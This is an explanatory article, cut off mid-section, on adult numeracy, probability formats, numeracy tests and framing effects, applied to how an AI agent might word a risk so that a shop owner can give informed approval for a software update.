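# Numeracy and how an AI should present probabilities to different people

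## Numeracy and the ways a probability can be stated

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers. Psychologists who study decisions apply the word mainly to proportions, percentages and probabilities, because these describe risks, such as the chance that a treatment has side effects or that an investment fails. People differ widely in this skill. The same probability can be presented as a percentage, a count of cases, a phrase or a picture, and the form can change what people understand and choose.

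Doctors have long had to explain risks to patients, who need to understand a risk before they consent to it. Designers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, now face a similar problem, because an agent often needs approval from its principal, the person it acts for, before it takes a risky step. Most of the evidence on how to word such a request comes from health and decision psychology, so applying it to AI agents is an extrapolation.

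### Numeracy, statistical numeracy and risk literacy

One of the broadest definitions of numeracy comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that tests adults' skills about once a decade. It defines numeracy as any use of mathematical information, including critical reasoning about it, to handle the situations of adult life. According to the OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, the experts behind the current wording removed the word "ability" because they believe all adults can learn mathematics, and they thought the word implied an inborn gift that some people lack. In everyday use, though, an ability is simply what a person can do now. Of the survey's 80 numeracy questions, 28 concern data and chance; the others deal with quantities, shapes and relationships such as rates of change.

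Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring Risk Literacy*, use the narrower term "statistical numeracy" for an understanding of how to calculate with probabilities, such as how to compare two of them or turn one into a proportion. They treat it as one source of risk literacy, the ability to interpret information about risk accurately and act on it. Someone with high statistical numeracy can still have low risk literacy. They may easily convert 2% into 2 in 100 but never ask whether a drug caused the side effects or merely came before them. *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting* draws this distinction, and cites an argument by the risk researcher Aven that risk literacy should include basic scientific skills such as telling correlation from causation. Much of the research on decisions measures statistical numeracy but calls it numeracy.

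Numeracy partly overlaps with intelligence. Cokely and colleagues gave 300 people in Berlin, most of them current or former students, a short numeracy test and several other mental tests. Numeracy scores correlated at 0.53 with fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve unfamiliar puzzles, and at 0.25 with vocabulary. Numeracy and fluid intelligence therefore shared about 28% of their variation (0.53 squared). The numeracy test also predicted how well people understood everyday risks, such as claims about toothpaste or a weather forecast, and did so almost as well after the researchers allowed for fluid intelligence. Students cover a narrow range of ability, so the overlap could well be larger in the general population.

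Education doesn't guarantee numeracy either. Cokely and colleagues describe an earlier study in which about a fifth of well-educated adults in North Carolina failed questions on the size of a risk. *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency* cites research in which numeracy explained differences in people's understanding of risk that education and general intelligence did not.

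### How common low numeracy is

The OECD's latest survey tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies and grouped the results into six bands, from "below Level 1" to Level 5. On average, 31% of adults scored at or below Level 1 in literacy or numeracy, according to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, a chapter of *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026). The share was 13% in Japan, 24% in England, 37% in the United States and 61% in Chile. Some of these adults may have scored low because they were weak in the language of the test. The 31% also includes 1.6 percentage points for people who couldn't take the test because of a language barrier, whose scores the OECD estimated from their backgrounds.

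That headline figure combines literacy and numeracy. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that, on average, 25% of adults have low numeracy, with 16% at Level 1 and 9% below it. Japan again has the smallest share (10%) and Chile the largest (56%). The average for low literacy is 26%. Since 31% of adults are low in at least one of the two skills, about 26 + 25 − 31 = 20% must be low in both. That leaves about 5% who read adequately but struggle with numbers. About four in five adults with low numeracy therefore also have low literacy, so a page of careful written explanation will not be enough to help most of them. Another 14% of adults reach Level 4 or 5 in numeracy. The OECD's *Adult numeracy skills* describes people at these levels as able to work with rates and ratios and judge statistical claims critically.

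People at Level 1 can do useful sums, but the standard is modest. The OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* describes a typical Level 1 task called Bike Tour. An advertisement lists the distance for each of three days, all two-digit numbers, and the question asks for the length of the "complete tour". The advertisement never uses that phrase, so the reader has to work out that they need to add the distances. An easier task, just below Level 1, asks for the total number of moving boxes for five rooms when no room needs more than ten. At Level 2, one task is to find the three biggest categories of spending in a budgeting app's doughnut chart. The levels describe the odds of solving a task rather than fixed limits. A person who scores 200, near the middle of Level 1, has a 67% chance of solving a Level 1 task and a 26% chance of solving one at Level 2.

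The step between those two levels matters a good deal to anyone presenting a risk. Adults at Level 1 can identify a correct percentage in a given situation, while adults at Level 2 can do simple calculations with percentages, according to *Improving the Quality of Numeracy Skills* by Tout et al., who belonged to the expert group behind the survey's numeracy questions. They also stress how much of a numeracy task is reading. They cite 1970s studies of school pupils in which more than half of the obstacles arose before any calculation, while pupils were reading the problem, making sense of it or working out what mathematics it called for.

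### One risk in nine formats

Suppose an AI agent looks after a small shop's computers. The ordering system needs an update, and the agent asks the owner to approve one of two versions. The quick one has a 3% chance of losing a day's orders. The slow one has a 1% chance of doing so but closes the shop for four hours. These figures are made up, and a real agent would rarely know such risks so exactly.

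A probability format is a way of expressing a probability. Two formats are equivalent if a reader can recover the same facts about the outcomes and their probabilities from either.

| Format | Quick update | Slow update | Can the owner recover 3% and 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 3% | 1% | Yes |
| Frequency out of 100 | 3 in 100 | 1 in 100 | Yes |
| "1 in N" | 1 in 33 | 1 in 100 | Yes, apart from rounding |
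| Chance of no loss | 97% safe | 99% safe | Yes, by subtracting from 100 |
| Icon array | 3 coloured squares of 100 | 1 coloured square of 100 | Yes, by counting |
| Relative risk | Three times the risk | (the comparison) | No |
| Absolute difference | Two points more | (the comparison) | No |
| Phrase | "Unlikely" | "Unlikely" | No |
| At least one loss in 12 updates | About 31% | About 11% | Yes, with a calculation |

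Most of the conversions are simple. A 3% chance is about 1 in 33, because 100 divided by 3 is 33.3, and it means that 97 updates in 100 happen without a loss. An icon array shows both the 3 losses and the 97 updates without one, using a grid of symbols, usually 100, with the affected cases in a different colour. A natural frequency is a count that keeps the group sizes visible, such as 8 of the 10 people who have a disease. It helps when one probability depends on another, as with the result of a medical test, but the shop doesn't need it to make its choice.

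"Unlikely" loses the most. It fits both updates equally well, which leaves the owner with no reason to close the shop at all.

Relative risk is one probability divided by another, here 3% ÷ 1% = 3. The absolute difference is one minus the other, here 3% − 1% = 2 percentage points. Neither shows the starting level. "Three times the risk" also describes 60% against 20%, or three in a million against one in a million, and "two points more" also describes 52% against 50%. An owner who had both figures could work out the starting level, but hardly anyone would. If the slow update's risk is *x* per cent, then 3*x* = *x* + 2, so *x* is 1. The agent could also report that the slow update cuts the risk by two thirds (2 ÷ 3 = 67%), which is accurate and sounds large but also omits the starting level.

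The owner can weigh the absolute difference against the closure, which she can't do with "three times the risk" alone. The difference is 2 in 100, or 1 in 50, so if she always took the slow update, she would on average close the shop 50 times, for 200 hours in all, to save one day's orders. That might still be worthwhile if a lost day drives customers away for good or if the four hours can fall at night.

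People often have to weigh risks stated in different formats. *Numeracy and Risk Literacy* (Garcia-Retamero, Sobkow and colleagues, 2019) opens with a hypothetical patient who has a 1 in 23 lifetime risk of bowel cancer. Regular screening would lower that risk by 40%, but carries a 2% risk of perforating the bowel. To compare the benefit with the harm, the patient has to convert both to the same scale. One in 23 is about 4.3%, and 40% of that is about 1.7 percentage points. Screening would therefore prevent cancer in slightly fewer people than the 2% who would have a perforation, although the two harms are different in kind. The example doesn't specify whether the 2% applies to each screening or to a lifetime of them.

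Repetition changes the shop's figures too. Suppose that the agent runs one update a month and that each run carries the same risk, whatever happened in the others. The chance that twelve quick updates all go well is 0.97 multiplied by itself twelve times:

- Quick: 1 − 0.97¹² = 1 − 0.694 = 0.306, or about 31%
- Slow: 1 − 0.99¹² = 1 − 0.886 = 0.114, or about 11%

Multiplying 12 × 3% gives the average number of losses per year, 0.36, which counts a year with two losses twice, rather than the 31% chance of at least one loss. Over the year, the gap in risk between the two kinds of update grows from 2 percentage points to 19, while the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.7. Someone who knows the number of updates and that they are assumed to be independent can recover the 3% from the 31%, but only by taking a twelfth root. The yearly risk also needs to be shown with the yearly closure time, since twelve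 slow updates close the shop for 48 hours.

Even a complete probability is only part of the request. Someone told only "97% safe" doesn't learn what happens in the other 3% of cases, and none of the nine formats includes the closure unless the agent adds it. Two versions of the request are fully equivalent only if they name the same outcomes and let the reader work out the same probabilities.

Treating two formats as equivalent also assumes that the reader can convert between them. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, cites a US national survey in which a quarter of people could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk. About 30% could not convert 20 in 100 to a percentage, and about 75% could not convert 1 in 1,000. Those people may take "1 in 33 against 1 in 100" and "3% against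 1%" as different messages, even though both pairs state the same risks.

### Why approval needs understanding

The agent can do the arithmetic, but it asks the owner because only she can decide how much a day's orders matter to her compared with four hours of trade. Her yes is evidence of how she weighs the two only if weighing them differently could have changed her answer.

If she thinks 1 in 100 is a bigger risk than 1 in 33, the quick update will look both safer and faster. She will approve it whether she dreads losing orders or hardly minds, so the agent learns nothing about what she wants from her approval, even though it is sincere. If she dreads the loss and would gladly have closed the shop to avoid it, the agent now has permission to do something she would have refused had she understood the numbers.

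Medicine has long relied on this kind of approval. Cokely and colleagues observe that many efforts to support informed and shared decisions rest on the mistaken assumption that the people deciding are numerate. Asking the owner whether she has understood is a weak safeguard. *Visual aids improve diagnostic inferences and metacognitive judgment calibration* describes a study in which patients judged what a positive medical test meant from figures on the test's accuracy and on how common the disease was. Many got it wrong, especially those with low numeracy, and they greatly overestimated how accurate their answers were. That task is much harder than comparing 3% with 1%, so the owner may be less overconfident than they were. If she asks no questions, that isn't good evidence that she has understood either. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues report that less numerate patients often avoid asking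 their doctors questions and tend to prefer a doctor who decides for them.

An owner can have good reasons to hand over the decision. She may say that she would accept almost any closure to avoid losing a day's orders, and leave the percentages to the agent. That instruction reflects her priorities even if she never looks at a number. But the agent may not be able to distinguish it from agreement to a risk she has misread, which does not reflect her priorities.

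## How numeracy is measured, and how well a short test sorts individuals

If the agent knew how well the shop owner understands percentages, it could better judge how much to rely on her yes. Psychologists have several short numeracy tests, most of which take less than five minutes. But they designed these tests mainly for research on groups, and one person's score is much less exact than a group's average.

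### From three questions to eleven

Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues published one of the shortest numeracy tests in 1997, in a study of how numeracy affects people's understanding of the benefit of breast-cancer screening. The test's three questions cover chance, proportions and percentages. *Numeracy*, a reference page from the Canadian business school UBC Sauder, gives this example: how often would a fair coin come up heads in 1,000 flips?

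Three questions allow only four scores, from 0 to 3. *General performance on a numeracy scale among highly educated samples* (Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer, 2001) kept those three and added eight on health risks. The new questions listed by UBC Sauder include picking the biggest risk from 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and turning 20 out of 100 into a percentage. The study's 463 participants were the well-educated North Carolina adults mentioned earlier, all aged 40 or over. Only 18% answered all of the original questions correctly, and 32% answered all of the new ones correctly.

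The subject of a question seems to make little difference to how well it measures numeracy. Moriishi, Takano and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Factor Structure of Objective Health Literacy and Numeracy Scales*, gave five tests of numeracy and health knowledge to 16,097 adults in Japan. People who did well on sums about dice also tended to do well on sums about diabetes, and a statistical analysis grouped all the numerical questions together as one skill. A score from questions about dice should therefore help a doctor predict how a patient will handle medical risks. The same is probably true for the risks of a software update, though the researchers didn't test that.

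The eleven questions were too easy for younger students. Cokely and colleagues tested 300 people in Berlin, whose average age was 26. The average score was 9.7 out of 11, and nobody scored below 5. In a British study that Cokely and colleagues cite, trainee doctors averaged 95%, and 64% had a perfect score. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect, which means that so many people score near the maximum that the test can't separate the able from the very able. It can also make numeracy look less important than it is, because a test on which nearly everyone gets the same score can't predict who will make better decisions.

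### Self-ratings in place of sums

Many people dislike maths tests, and researchers find them awkward to run by telephone. In *Measuring numeracy without a math test*, Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2007) asked people to rate their own numeracy instead. They compared 49 such questions with existing tests among 703 members of the public at two hospitals, and kept eight for their Subjective Numeracy Scale. Four are about skill, such as "How good are you at working with fractions?" The other four are about preferences, such as how helpful a person finds the tables and graphs in newspaper stories.

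People found the self-ratings less stressful and frustrating than the eleven-question test. Half of those who completed the self-ratings volunteered for another study, compared with 8% of those who took the test. The size of that gap is very uncertain, but an agent that depends on its owner's goodwill should take it into account.

The self-ratings also looked accurate at first. They correlated with scores on the eleven-question test at 0.63 to 0.68. A companion paper, *Validation of the subjective numeracy scale* (2007), found that the self-ratings predicted people's understanding of risk nearly as well as a maths test did.

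Later studies found weaker correlations. In *The numeric understanding measures*, Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues (2023) gave the self-ratings and several maths tests to 600 online workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The self-ratings correlated with the tests at only 0.34 to 0.44. In Japan, Moriishi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45. Part of the drop may be due to how Fagerlin and colleagues built the scale. They chose the best 8 of 49 questions, which tends to make a scale look better in the samples used to choose them. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.45 means that about 35% of people land in the top half on one measure and the bottom half on the other, compared with 50% by chance.

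### The Berlin Numeracy Test

Cokely and colleagues went back to math problems, but used harder ones to distinguish levels of numeracy among educated people. They started with 28 candidate questions and kept four.

The first question is about a town of 1,000 people. The choir has 500 members, 100 of them men, and 300 of the 500 people outside the choir are men. What is the probability that a randomly chosen man sings in the choir? The town has 100 + 300 = 400 men, and 100 of them are in the choir, so the answer is 25%. Someone who divides by the 500 choir members instead gets 20%, which is the probability that a choir member is a man.

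The hardest question is about a forest where 20% of the mushrooms are red. A red mushroom has a 20% chance of being poisonous, and any other mushroom has a 5% chance. What is the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red?

- Red and poisonous: 20% × 20% = 4% of all mushrooms
- Another colour and poisonous: 80% × 5% = 4% of all mushrooms

The answer is 50%, because there are as many poisonous red mushrooms as poisonous mushrooms of other colors. Natural frequencies make this easier to see. Of 100 mushrooms, 4 red ones and 4 others are poisonous, so 4 of the 8 poisonous mushrooms are red.

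In the computer version nobody answers all four questions. The program chooses each question according to the previous answer, and everyone starts with the choir:

- **Choir wrong:** the next question is how often a five-sided die will show an odd number in 50 throws (30). A wrong answer puts the person in the bottom quarter, and a right one in the second quarter.
- **Choir right:** the next question is about a loaded six-sided die on which a six is twice as likely as any other number. How many sixes will it show in 70 throws (20)? A right answer puts the person in the top quarter. After a wrong answer comes the mushroom question, which leads to the top quarter if right and the third quarter if wrong.

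The researchers chose the questions so that about half of the people who reach each one get it right. The test takes 2.6 minutes on average because it skips questions that are far too easy or too hard for the person taking it. The "quarters" are only approximate. If exactly half got each question right, the third quarter would hold 12.5% of people and the top quarter 37.5%. Among 2,379 students in 14 countries, the actual shares were 18% and 31%.

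Cokely and colleagues report 21 studies with 5,336 people. In the Berlin sample, they compared how well their test and the two older ones predicted people's understanding of everyday risks. They report standardized betas, which give the expected rise in understanding, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of test score. The beta was 0.29 for the computer version of their test, 0.34 for a paper version with all four questions, and 0.20 for each of the older tests.

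Squaring these betas gives the share of the variation in understanding that each test accounts for, which is about 8% to 12% for the Berlin test and 4% for each older test. The relative improvement is large, but most of the variation remains unexplained. Part of the unexplained variation is noise, since the measure of understanding had only five questions. On the paper version, people in the bottom quarter got 66% of those questions right, and people in the top quarter got 84%.

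The other difficulty is that the quarters compare a person with educated people, mostly students. Cokely and colleagues warn that the test separates people less well when they have less schooling. When they gave it to 1,612 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, 49% fell in the bottom quarter, so a shop owner who lands there might be about as numerate as the typical online worker. Student samples also varied widely, with 48% of a Spanish sample in the bottom quarter and 75% of a sample from Tsinghua University in China in the top one.

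### Scales with a wider range

The older tests were too easy for many people and the Berlin test was too hard for many others, so Cokely and colleagues suggest adding Schwartz's three questions to their own four Berlin questions. Among 206 Mechanical Turk workers, scores on Schwartz's questions bunched towards the top and scores on the Berlin test bunched towards the bottom, but the combined scores spread evenly on both sides of the average.

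Weller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2013), in *Development and testing of an abbreviated numeracy scale*, wanted a short test whose questions ranged widely in difficulty. They gave 18 existing questions to two large samples that varied widely in age and education, and used a Rasch analysis to choose eight. A Rasch analysis places people and questions on the same scale, so that a person's chance of a right answer depends on how far their ability is above or below the question's difficulty. Researchers can then drop questions that are about as difficult as others and keep those that fill gaps in the range.

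Two of the eight questions come from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A low score can therefore reflect haste as well as weak arithmetic. The puzzles are also famous, so people who take many online surveys may remember the answers.

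Silverstein and colleagues wrote 84 new questions to get round that problem. One of their tests, the A-NUM, draws on 13 of them, but each person answers only four, which the program selects as it goes along. The difficulty ratings are useful in themselves. Silverstein and colleagues rate each question by the level of ability at which a person has an even chance of solving it:

| Question | Ability needed for an even chance |
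|---|---|
| Double a 7% risk | Bottom 1% |
| Turn 60 out of 300 into a percentage | 14th percentile |
| Odd numbers in 150 throws of a five-sided die | 50th percentile |
| A version of the mushroom question, with fish | 97th percentile |
| Risk over two years, given a 60% risk in one year | 99th percentile |

The third question is almost the same as the easiest one in the Berlin test. Someone of average ability among these online workers has only a 50% chance of solving it, so the Berlin test can do little to distinguish between people in the lower half, who are the ones an agent would most need to identify.

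The last question requires the same reasoning as calculating the shop's yearly risk. The chance of escaping both times is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the expected answer is 84%. The question may be hard partly because it doesn't state that the two years are independent. Even so, an owner who hears "3% per update" is unlikely to work out the yearly risk herself.

*From Development to Validation* (Karagianni and Tsaousis, 2025) describes Numetrive, another computerized test that adapts to the person, which measures numerical reasoning in general.

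### How much one score reveals

Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from real differences in skill. The rest comes from noise, such as slips, lucky guesses or a question that happens to suit one person. Researchers often estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how strongly people's answers to different questions correlate. In the Berlin sample, alpha for the four-question paper test was 0.59, below the 0.7 that researchers usually aim for.

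The standard error of measurement turns this into points on the scale. It is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by the square root of the unreliable share:

1.21 × √(1 − 0.59) = 1.21 × 0.64 ≈ 0.8 points

A 95% band extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 1.5 points. If the owner scores 2 out of 4, her score is compatible with a true level anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5, which covers most of the scale. Narrowing the band to half a point either way would require a reliability of about 0.96.

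The same calculation gives wide bands for the other tests:

| Test and sample | Possible scores | Standard deviation | Reliability | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, Berlin | 0–3 | 0.82 | 0.52 | ±1.1 |
| Lipkus, Berlin | 0–11 | 1.38 | 0.54 | ±1.8 |
| Lipkus (10 questions), Japan | 0–10 | 2.34 | 0.79 | ±2.1 |
| Berlin test on paper, Berlin | 0–4 | 1.21 | 0.59 | ±1.5 |
| Weller, US online workers | 0–8 | 1.98 | 0.74 | ±2.0 |

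The two Lipkus rows show why a high reliability can mislead. Reliability was much higher among the Japanese adults (0.79) than among the Berlin students (0.54), yet the band for one person is no narrower. The Japanese adults differed more from one another, so the same amount of noise made up a smaller share of the total variation in scores. *Associations Between Numeracy, Mathematics Anxiety, Perceived Teaching Quality and Medication Calculation Competence*, a study of nursing students, reports a reliability of 0.83 for the eleven questions.

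Cokely and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they had people take the Berlin test twice, five days apart. The two scores correlated at 0.91, which would shrink the band to about 0.7 points either way. But only 13 people took part, and they may have remembered their answers. The result also shows only that people answer the same four questions consistently, not that they would do equally well on four different ones.

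Scores on different tests agree less closely. Among Silverstein and colleagues' 600 online workers, the Berlin and Weller tests correlated at 0.60. If scores follow a bell curve, as assumed before, about three in ten people would score in the top half on one test and the bottom half on the other.

The tests are still useful for research. In the average score of 100 people, individual errors largely cancel out, and the standard error of measurement falls from 0.8 points to 0.08. A researcher can then detect a modest difference between groups, even though the test puts many individuals in the wrong group. An agent that chose its wording from one owner's score would still face the full 0.8-point error. The same problem affects Cokely and colleagues' proposal to tailor risk information to each person's test result. An agent that guessed numeracy from conversation would first have to show that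 its guesses were at least as accurate as the test.

### Confidence with numbers

The Subjective Numeracy Scale gives more consistent results than the Berlin test. *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors* used both and found a reliability of 0.87 for the subjective scale and 0.59 for the Berlin test. A three-question version of the subjective scale is also reliable, with values of 0.67 to 0.86 cited in *Association of Social Determinants of Health With Hospital Readmission and Mortality*. But high reliability doesn't show that the scale measures numeracy accurately, because much of what it measures is confidence, and people can be consistently wrong about how good they are with numbers.

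*Understanding Health Risk Comprehension* found that measured and self-rated numeracy were each linked to how well people understood risks, even after allowing for the other, and concluded that self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test. In *Math Anxiety and Metacognition*, people with higher self-ratings did better on tasks with numbers and were more confident about them. They were also more confident on a version that used letters in place of numbers, but their self-ratings did not predict how well they did on it.

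Confidence still matters because it affects whether people engage with numbers at all. Peters, Tompkins and colleagues (2019), in *Despite high objective numeracy, lower numeric confidence*, studied numeric skill and confidence in patients with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. Their statistical model predicted that the disease would be active enough to need more treatment in 7% of patients with high skill and high confidence, 31% of those with high skill and low confidence, and 44% of those with low skill and high confidence.

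The study included only 91 patients, according to *Math skills aren't enough to get through hard decisions*, the researchers' own account in The Conversation. In a study of 4,572 Americans, they again found that people whose skill and confidence didn't match fared worst, this time financially. Neither study can show that the mismatch caused the bad outcomes, since illness or debt could also lower a person's confidence.

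None of these studies examined how people approve an agent's actions. If the pattern extends to those decisions, self-ratings would fail where the agent most needs them. An owner with low skill and high confidence would rate herself as good with numbers and approve the quick update without asking any questions. A capable owner who doubts herself might ask the agent to decide, even though she could have weighed 3% against four hours of closure herself.

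### Graph literacy

An agent could spare the owner some of the arithmetic by showing her a picture, but reading it takes graph literacy, the ability to read information off graphs and draw conclusions from it. In *Graph Literacy*, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2011) developed a 13-question test of this skill for health information and gave it to national samples in Germany and the United States. The questions cover three abilities, which the shop's icon arrays can illustrate. The owner reads the data when she counts three coloured squares, reads between the data when she compares that array with the one for the slow update, and reads beyond the data when she uses both arrays to judge what might happen over a year.

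About a third of the people in the two countries had both low graph literacy and low numeracy. So a picture may not help many of the people who struggle most with percentages, and a numeracy score alone isn't enough to identify them.

The quick test for graph literacy is even less reliable than those for numeracy. *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?* used a four-question version and reports an alpha of 0.33, which it describes as not unusual for a short test of varied skills. At that reliability, the 95% band around one person's score is 1.6 standard deviations either way. Guessing the average without any test would give a band of 1.96 standard deviations either way, so the four questions narrow it by less than a fifth. Longer tests exist, but *Measuring and predicting variation in the difficulty of questions about data visualizations* (2025) concludes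 that the field still lacks a coherent set of reliable and valid tests.

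## Framing effects in people with low and high numeracy

A numeracy score would be more useful to an agent if it showed how strongly the wording of a request will sway someone. The agent could tell the shop owner that the quick update is "97% safe" or that it has a 3% chance of losing a day's orders. She can work out either figure from the other, but people tend to judge an option more favorably when they hear the positive one. Psychologists call it a framing effect when describing the same facts as gains or as losses changes people's judgment. Several studies, covering two kinds of framing, have tested whether the effect is stronger in people with low numeracy.

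Attribute framing means describing a single feature in positive or negative terms. For example, people rate ground beef described as 75% lean more highly than ground beef described as 25% fat. *Outcome proportions, numeracy, and attribute‐framing bias* (2020) cites a meta-analysis that puts the average effect at about half a standard deviation, which is moderately large for psychology.

In risky-choice framing, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. The best-known example is the Asian Disease Problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so on average it also saves 200. Most people choose the certain programme. Others read the same problem in terms of deaths. In this version,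 400 people will die under the first programme, while the second offers a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Most people who read this version choose the gamble.

### Exam marks and a patient's risk of violence

The idea that numeracy protects people from framing owes much to Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and decision making*. Two of their four experiments concern the wording of a number. (The others, on ratio bias and the appeal of bets, are about the feelings that numbers arouse.)

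In the first experiment, 100 students rated the exam performance of five psychology students from −3 (very poor) to +3 (very good). Some read that Emily, one of the five, had got 74% of her answers correct, and others that she had got 26% incorrect. Ratings were higher when the results were given as the percentage correct, and the gap was wider among less numerate raters. It stayed wider after the researchers allowed for the raters' self-reported scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, as a rough proxy for intelligence.

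Peters and colleagues think that numerate people convert the percentage they are given into its complement. A numerate person who reads that Emily got "74% correct" works out that she also got 26% wrong, and one who reads "26% incorrect" works out that she got 74% right. Both rate her with the same two facts in mind, so their ratings should be close. A person who doesn't convert has only one number and the pleasant or unpleasant word attached to it.

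The subtraction is easy, and most of the less numerate students could surely have done it if asked. If this explanation is right, they differ from the more numerate students mainly in whether they do it unprompted. A test that asks the shop owner to turn 97% into 3% would therefore show whether she can convert the number, but not whether she will do so unprompted when an agent asks for her approval.

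The second experiment compared a percentage with a count. Participants read about Mr James Jones, a patient whom a mental health hospital was considering discharging. One group read that of every 100 patients like him, 10% would commit an act of violence in the first several months after leaving. The other group read that 10 would. Both versions describe the harm, so they differ in format rather than frame, but the proposed explanation is the same, that numerate people should have both versions in mind whichever one they read.

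Peters, in *Numeracy and risk perception*, a set of lecture slides, gives the average ratings of how dangerous Mr Jones seemed:

| | "10%" | "10 of every 100" |
|---|---|---|
| Less numerate | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| More numerate | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The less numerate participants saw much less danger when the risk was given as a percentage, even though the two sentences were almost identical. The more numerate gave both nearly the same rating. But the statistics on the slides imply that only 46 people took part, or about a dozen for each number in the table.

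### How well the results held up

*Revisiting the links between numeracy and decision making* (Zhu and Feldman, 2023) repeated all four experiments with 860 American workers on Mechanical Turk. The study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected data. Every participant did all four tasks and then took the numeracy tests. Participants promised not to look up the answers, but nobody could check whether they had.

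The exam result was replicated, with less numerate people again showing a larger framing effect, but the difference was small. The interaction between framing and numeracy had a partial eta squared of 0.01 (90% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.02), which means it accounted for about 1% of the variation in people's ratings after setting aside the variation due to the other effects.

The result for Mr Jones was less clear. When Zhu and Feldman divided people into low- and high-numeracy groups, as the original researchers had, numeracy did not detectably change the effect of the format (partial eta squared 0.00, interval 0.00 to 0.01), but a link appeared when they used the full range of scores. FORRT's *Numeracy and Decision Making*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed.

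There are good reasons to analyze the full range of numeracy scores. The original experiments counted scores of 2 to 8 out of 11 as low and 9 to 11 as high, which groups a person who scores 8 with one who scores 2 rather than one who scores 9. In their *Reply to decision letter reviews*, published by Peer Community in Registered Reports, Zhu and Feldman argue that this kind of split wastes information and makes real links harder to detect. Still, a link that appears in one reasonable analysis and disappears in another is weak support for choosing between "3%" and "3 in 100" based on someone's score.

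The original studies were also too small to measure an effect of this size. An interaction needs a partial eta squared of about 0.09 to be significant at the 5% level with 46 people in four groups, and about 0.04 with 100 people. A true effect of 0.01 can reach significance only when chance makes it look several times larger, so readers of the 2006 results would naturally have overestimated the effect of numeracy.

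Other studies of attribute framing have had mixed results. In the first of two experiments in *Outcome proportions, numeracy, and attribute‐framing bias*, 139 Hebrew-speaking undergraduates rated an optional course from statements such as a 75% chance that the lecturer would put the slides online, or a 25% chance that the lecturer would not. In the second, 420 Mechanical Turk workers rated a hotel after reading what share of its guests were pleased or displeased. The table gives the framing effects in standard deviations for the first experiment:

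| Percentages in the two versions | Less numerate | More numerate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% good or 10% bad | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 75% good or 25% bad | 1.39 | 0.76 |
| 60% good or 40% bad | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The less numerate showed a larger effect in every row, although the overall difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 7% of the time). In the hotel experiment, the groups differed noticeably only at 75% and 25%, where the effects were 1.86 and 1.19, and the overall difference was far from significant (p = 0.32). One suggestion in the paper is that 90% and 60% are easier to interpret, because people can read them as "almost certain" and "little better than chance". Emily's 74% is close to 75%, where numeracy seemed to matter most, so the exam task may have been especially likely to reveal a difference between the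 groups.

In these experiments, less numerate people's ratings fell about as much as those of more numerate people when the share of pleased guests fell from 90% to 60%. This is evidence against a rival to the conversion explanation, that less numerate people pay little attention to the size of a number and respond to the word beside it. If they did, their ratings should have barely changed. Conversion remains a plausible explanation, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

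*Health numeracy in Japan* compared ratings of a surgical risk expressed as a survival rate and as a death rate. More numerate people rated both alike. Less numerate people rated the survival rate as riskier, which is the reverse of the usual framing effect. Perhaps some of them took the larger number to mean a larger risk. If so, an AI that told a less numerate person "97% safe" could alarm her rather than reassure her, and it couldn't assume that positive wording always makes a risk look smaller to people with low numeracy.

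In *The Role of Numeracy in Judgment and Decision Making*, Sobków, Jurewicz and colleagues (2025) tried to replicate eleven findings with 209 Polish speakers and found no significant link between numeracy and the strength of the framing effect. This isn't strong evidence against a link, because if the true interaction is as small as Zhu and Feldman's, a study of 209 people with a similar design would detect it only about 30% of the time.

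There doesn't seem to be a meta-analysis of studies on numeracy and framing. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* reviews studies of a related idea, that people who think more deliberately are less swayed by framing, and notes that these studies have also tended to find small effects.

### Different routes to the same choice

Attribute framing involves a single number, which is easy to convert, but a risky choice has several numbers to keep track of. Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, examined whether numeracy still matters in risky choices. In their study, 108 students on a marketing course in Iowa read five versions of the Asian Disease Problem. One was the original, with the disease moved to Sweden. The others were about shares in a bankrupt company, animals in the path of a wildfire, crops in a drought and people losing medical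 benefits.

Each student read all five in terms of gains or all five in terms of losses. They first marked their preference on a seven-point scale, from much preferring the certain option (1) to much preferring the gamble (7). Later they rated each option separately, from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good). This let the researchers check whether a student's preference followed from their ratings of the two options.

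Framing had no significant effect in the drought and medical-benefits versions. In both, the gamble was better on average than the certain option. In the drought, for example, the certain option saved 5,600 of 24,000 acres, while a one-third chance of saving them all is worth 8,000 acres. Peters and Levin therefore concentrated on the other three:

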